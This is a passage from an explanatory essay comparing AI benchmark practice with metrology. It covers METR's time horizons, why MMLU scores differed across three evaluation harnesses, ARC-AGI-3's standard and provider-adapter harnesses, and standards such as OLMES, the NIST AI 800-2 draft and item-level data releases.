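None of this obviously adds up to a factor of 33, and much of the gap probably reflects a real difference between tidy tasks and office work. But that doesn't mean METR measured its own quantity wrongly, because METR never said its tasks were a fair sample of what OpenAI employees do.

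### Would a second suite agree?

The time horizon comes closer than most benchmark scores to meeting the three conditions for separating a capability from its test, but it doesn't fully meet the first. Kwa and colleagues define the horizon without referring to a test set, while METR explains it on its results page as the length of a task "in our suite". Kwa concedes that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined", and METR reached the same conclusion from its January revision. A second team building its own suite would have to know what share of the tasks should be cybersecurity, how messy the tasks should be and how much the human professionals should know beforehand.

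No other group appears to have built its own suite covering the same broad range of software and research tasks and timed its own professionals on it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its numbers from METR, so it is not an independent check. It also describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. That is a different quantity, since the model in the worked example has a horizon of two hours but passes one in five eight-hour tasks.

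The nearest thing to a second realization is METR's study of other people's benchmarks. The tasks were independent of METR's, and several of the benchmarks gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But one group did all the analysis, and many of the human times were estimates. Mathematics contests also differ from software engineering, so there was no reason known in advance to expect the same number. The doubling times are somewhat better supported, since the mathematics, science and programming benchmarks all gave two to six months, although that is still a threefold range.

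A real test would be possible, because METR's intervals already imply how well two suites should agree. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing new sets of task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. In the middle of the range, the resulting intervals have typically extended a factor of two in each direction. For two independent suites from the same population, the errors combine in quadrature on a logarithmic scale, so in 95 per cent of cases the horizons should agree to within a factor of

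2^√2 ≈ 2.7

If METR estimated a model's time horizon at two hours and a second team estimated it at five, the two results would be compatible. An estimate of ten hours from the second team would suggest that the teams had sampled different kinds of task or timed different kinds of people.

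## Same questions, different scores: written instructions for running an AI test

Two teams can give the same AI model identical questions and report different scores. Each team has to decide how to word the prompt, which tools the model gets, how much it may remember from one step to the next, and what counts as a correct answer. These choices, together with the software that carries them out, make up the *harness*. For a unit such as the kilogram, written guidance on such choices belongs in the mise en pratique. The nearest equivalents in AI are recent, and some followed public arguments over scores that didn't match.

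### Three programs for one exam

In 2023 users of a public ranking of AI models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, than in its developers' own paper. The company that runs the ranking investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the harness. LLaMA's developers had adapted a program by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used one by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory. Hugging Face ran both, along with a third program from Stanford, on the same questions:

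| Model | Berkeley | Stanford | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The largest LLaMA model lost 15 points under EleutherAI's program, and Falcon 40B moved from third place to first.

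The prompts differed only slightly. Stanford's and EleutherAI's programs put "Question:" before each question, and EleutherAI's also put "Choices:" before the answers and left out the opening line that names the subject. The scoring rules differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the three programs used these probabilities in different ways:

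- Berkeley's compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the model's answer.
- Stanford's let the model produce its most probable token and marked it correct only if it was the right letter.
- EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose the right answer is C, but the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", with C in second place. Berkeley's program would mark the model right and Stanford's would mark it wrong. All three programs first showed the model five solved examples, which makes stray words less likely. That may be why the scores in the Berkeley and Stanford columns are so close.

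Comparing full answers raises another problem, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a short answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a long one has ten with a probability of 0.8 each, then

0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so the short answer wins. Programmers can correct for length by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. The long answer then wins, with −0.22 against −0.69. Neither rule is obviously right, and MMLU's questions don't settle the matter.

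EleutherAI's program lowered the scores of the strong models but raised those of the weakest. With four choices, guessing gives 25 per cent, so GPT-NeoX seemed to be doing little more than guessing when it had to pick a letter. Perhaps it could sometimes identify a plausible answer but couldn't match it to the right letter. If so, the letter-based programs were partly testing whether a model could handle the exam format.

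Hugging Face did not measure the effects of prompt and scoring separately. It considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average score, since that would bring out the most ability. But restricting a model to the four answer letters gives it a hint, which may help weak models too much. For many commercial models, the probabilities aren't available, so only Stanford's kind of scoring works.

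Volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's program to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. This made the scores comparable by convention, as when hardness laboratories adopt the same test cycle, but it didn't show that Berkeley's rule measured knowledge better.

After the repair, several issues still made MMLU scores hard to compare, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). Stanford's researchers therefore tested many models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and answer.

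### What a model may remember

A larger discrepancy appeared in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the median number among people who completed the same level.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

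OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. Its harness kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI chose the settings and tested its own model, so the result needed an outside check.

ARC Prize at first defended its approach, replying that official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was using two harnesses. The *standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

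ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of both for OpenAI's next model, at six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. With the standard harness, it changes the score by 45 points, but more reasoning doesn't always help. The model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so readers can't tell from the table whether that reversal is a real effect or chance.

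The adapter was also cheaper. At maximum effort, a run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

### Which score answers which question

Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent with the adapter in November, but scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness. The table also includes two rival models. Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score is from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is well above the model's standard score, so it was presumably obtained with an adapter.

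| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads in one column and OpenAI's in the other. The adapter scores are all so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models, while the standard scores span 31 points.

ARC Prize explains that the standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well each model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter score is therefore more useful to a company that plans to use a model through its developer's own software. It is also more useful for finding out whether models can learn unfamiliar games at all, because a failure on the standard harness may only mean that the model took poor notes. The standard score is more useful to someone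 who must run many models through one plain interface.

It is less clear which score best fits ARC Prize's aim of comparing AI with people. ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody has extra information or context. The people it tested had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model on the standard harness has access to its earlier thinking only through its notes, which is a reason to prefer the adapter's score. But ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the standard harness too.

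Extra tools make the test less like the one humans take. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. For a game with guards and moving patrols, it built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Scores show progress over time only if they come from the same harness. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results list 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September, but the September score came from a different harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise for two months.

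That rise is also evidence against the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, even with its reasoning kept and its history summarized. Neither the new model nor the better harness was enough by itself to produce 99.9 per cent.

### Writing the procedure down

OLMES, a standard that Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, is meant to prevent such disputes. It covers ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and prescribes the layout of the prompt and five solved examples for each test. Each model takes the test in two forms, one in which it picks a letter and one in which the program compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, and the higher score counts. A similar rule applied to Hugging Face's figures would give scores of 64 per cent for LLaMA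 65B and 33 per cent for GPT-NeoX, each from the format that suits the model better. The institute has since used OLMES to evaluate its own OLMo models.

AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft on 30 January 2026, takes a more general approach. It sets out voluntary practices for any automated benchmark of language models, in three stages: choosing the objective and the test, running the test, and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST did not plan to publish them, but some commenters have published their own.

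Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices. NIST gives four principles for designing a test procedure: comparability, relevance to conditions outside the test, control of costs, and getting the best performance from the model. These principles can conflict. Of ARC Prize's two harnesses, the standard one prioritizes comparability and the adapter prioritizes performance. A tester still has to choose which principle to prioritize, and should document the choice.

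The Princeton University researchers mainly want NIST to treat reliability as seriously as accuracy. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an AI agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. If it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it will succeed five times in a row with a probability of only

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

In the draft, testers choose the number of attempts per question by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers would make repeated attempts a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times themselves. They would also have testers systematically reword the instructions, because agents that coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive server, could still fail when a request was reworded.

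But their proposal goes beyond procedure. An agent's consistency and its ability to predict when it is likely to fail are separate quantities from its accuracy. Metrologists would define each of these quantities before writing instructions for measuring it.

The following table compares these documents, and ARC Prize's published testing policy, with a mise en pratique:

| | Mise en pratique | OLMES | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | ARC Prize's policy |
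|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the quantity | Yes, by reference to the unit's definition | No, takes each test as given | Leaves this to the evaluator | Only through its own games |
| Allows several methods | Yes, for the same quantity | Two, and the higher score counts | Yes | Two, with separate scores |
| Requires an uncertainty | Yes | No | Recommends one | No |
| Can change while the definition stays the same | Yes | Has no separate definition | Yes, since it defines no quantity itself | New harnesses give new scores |
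| Rests on comparisons between laboratories | Yes | No | No | No |

OLMES and the NIST draft have opposite weaknesses. OLMES is specific enough for two teams to get the same score, but it doesn't define what the score should represent. The NIST draft asks evaluators to define their objective, but because it covers every benchmark, it can't specify how to prompt a model on MMLU. The draft is closer to general advice on writing a mise en pratique than to an example of one.

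The second row shows the most important difference from the SI. A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere should give the same mass, but nobody expects ARC Prize's two harnesses to give the same score, because they measure different quantities, as the Rockwell A and C hardness scales do.

The makers of an AI test could follow the example of the kilogram and define the quantity before choosing how to measure it. For MMLU, they might define it as the share of questions on which a model can identify the right answer in any reasonable format. Scoring letters, full answers or generated text would then be three ways to estimate the same quantity, and the 15 points that LLaMA lost under EleutherAI's program would be an error to explain and correct. If they instead defined it as, for example, the share of questions for which a model produces the right letter, EleutherAI's program would be the wrong method.

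ARC Prize's policy has some features that metrologists would recognize. Three outside academics review its methods, though not each result, and its software is public. Before accepting a new score from an outside entrant, ARC Prize also checks that the results on the public and unpublished games agree to within 15 points, or 3 points for the older ARC-AGI-2. A metrologist would calculate such limits from the uncertainties of the two scores, but a single run isn't enough to estimate those uncertainties.

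Someone also has to check that testers follow the written rules. The policy caps a run on the unpublished games at $10,000, but the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

### Giving one test to several evaluators

In a key comparison for AI, several evaluators would run the same test on the same model, each with their own software. Hugging Face's study was a partial version, because one team ran all three programs. Governments have gone a little further. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and more countries have joined later exercises.

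Because everyone uses the same questions, only the random variation between runs should separate the scores. Suppose two laboratories each run a test of 1,000 questions once on the model from Miller's example, for which the variance of the answers to a single question averages 1/6. Each score then has a standard uncertainty of

√(1 / (6 × 1000)) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The uncertainty of the difference is 1.8 points, and with a multiple of two, the laboratories agree if their scores are within 3.7 points of each other. If each runs the test ten times, the limit falls to 1.2 points. A gap of three points would then almost certainly come from the harness or from some difference in the model itself, such as a setting or an update that one laboratory didn't know about.

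By this standard, the discrepancies in MMLU and ARC-AGI-3 were very large. The MMLU programs used the models' probabilities directly, so random variation can hardly have contributed to the 15-point discrepancy.

### Keeping the individual answers

If two laboratories publish only their total scores, say 74 and 71 per cent, they can tell that their scores differ, but not why. If they also publish the model's answer to each question, they can look for the 30 or more questions they scored differently. One program may, for example, have marked "C." wrong because of the full stop.

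*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish a record for each test item, including the question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every test run produces these records, but researchers routinely discard them after calculating the total score.

To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The number of models with results on each dataset ranges from 11 to 252. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, along with the model's settings. With such records, Hugging Face could have seen at once that its leaderboard and LLaMA's developers had used different prompts.

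The same records can help explain changes over time. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, but models released after June 2024 generally scored higher on it than models from before November 2023 did on the original. We can't tell from the totals whether the newer models were more capable or had seen the questions in training.

Publishing questions and answers makes contamination more likely, though the researchers consider this manageable. It is harder to manage for a test like ARC-AGI-3, whose official games have to stay unpublished. ARC Prize forbids companies from retaining the games but still expects some to leak over time. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing results by question number without the questions. Two laboratories could then see which questions they disagree on, though outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

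### Metrology in the EU's AI Act

European law already gives metrologists a small role in this work. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to be appropriately accurate and robust. It also requires the European Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with organizations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities.

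The duty falls on the Commission, and the article doesn't oblige any metrology institute to run comparisons or maintain a reference procedure. Companies must state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article itself doesn't prescribe a harness, so two companies could test similar products on the same questions and still declare figures that their customers can't compare.
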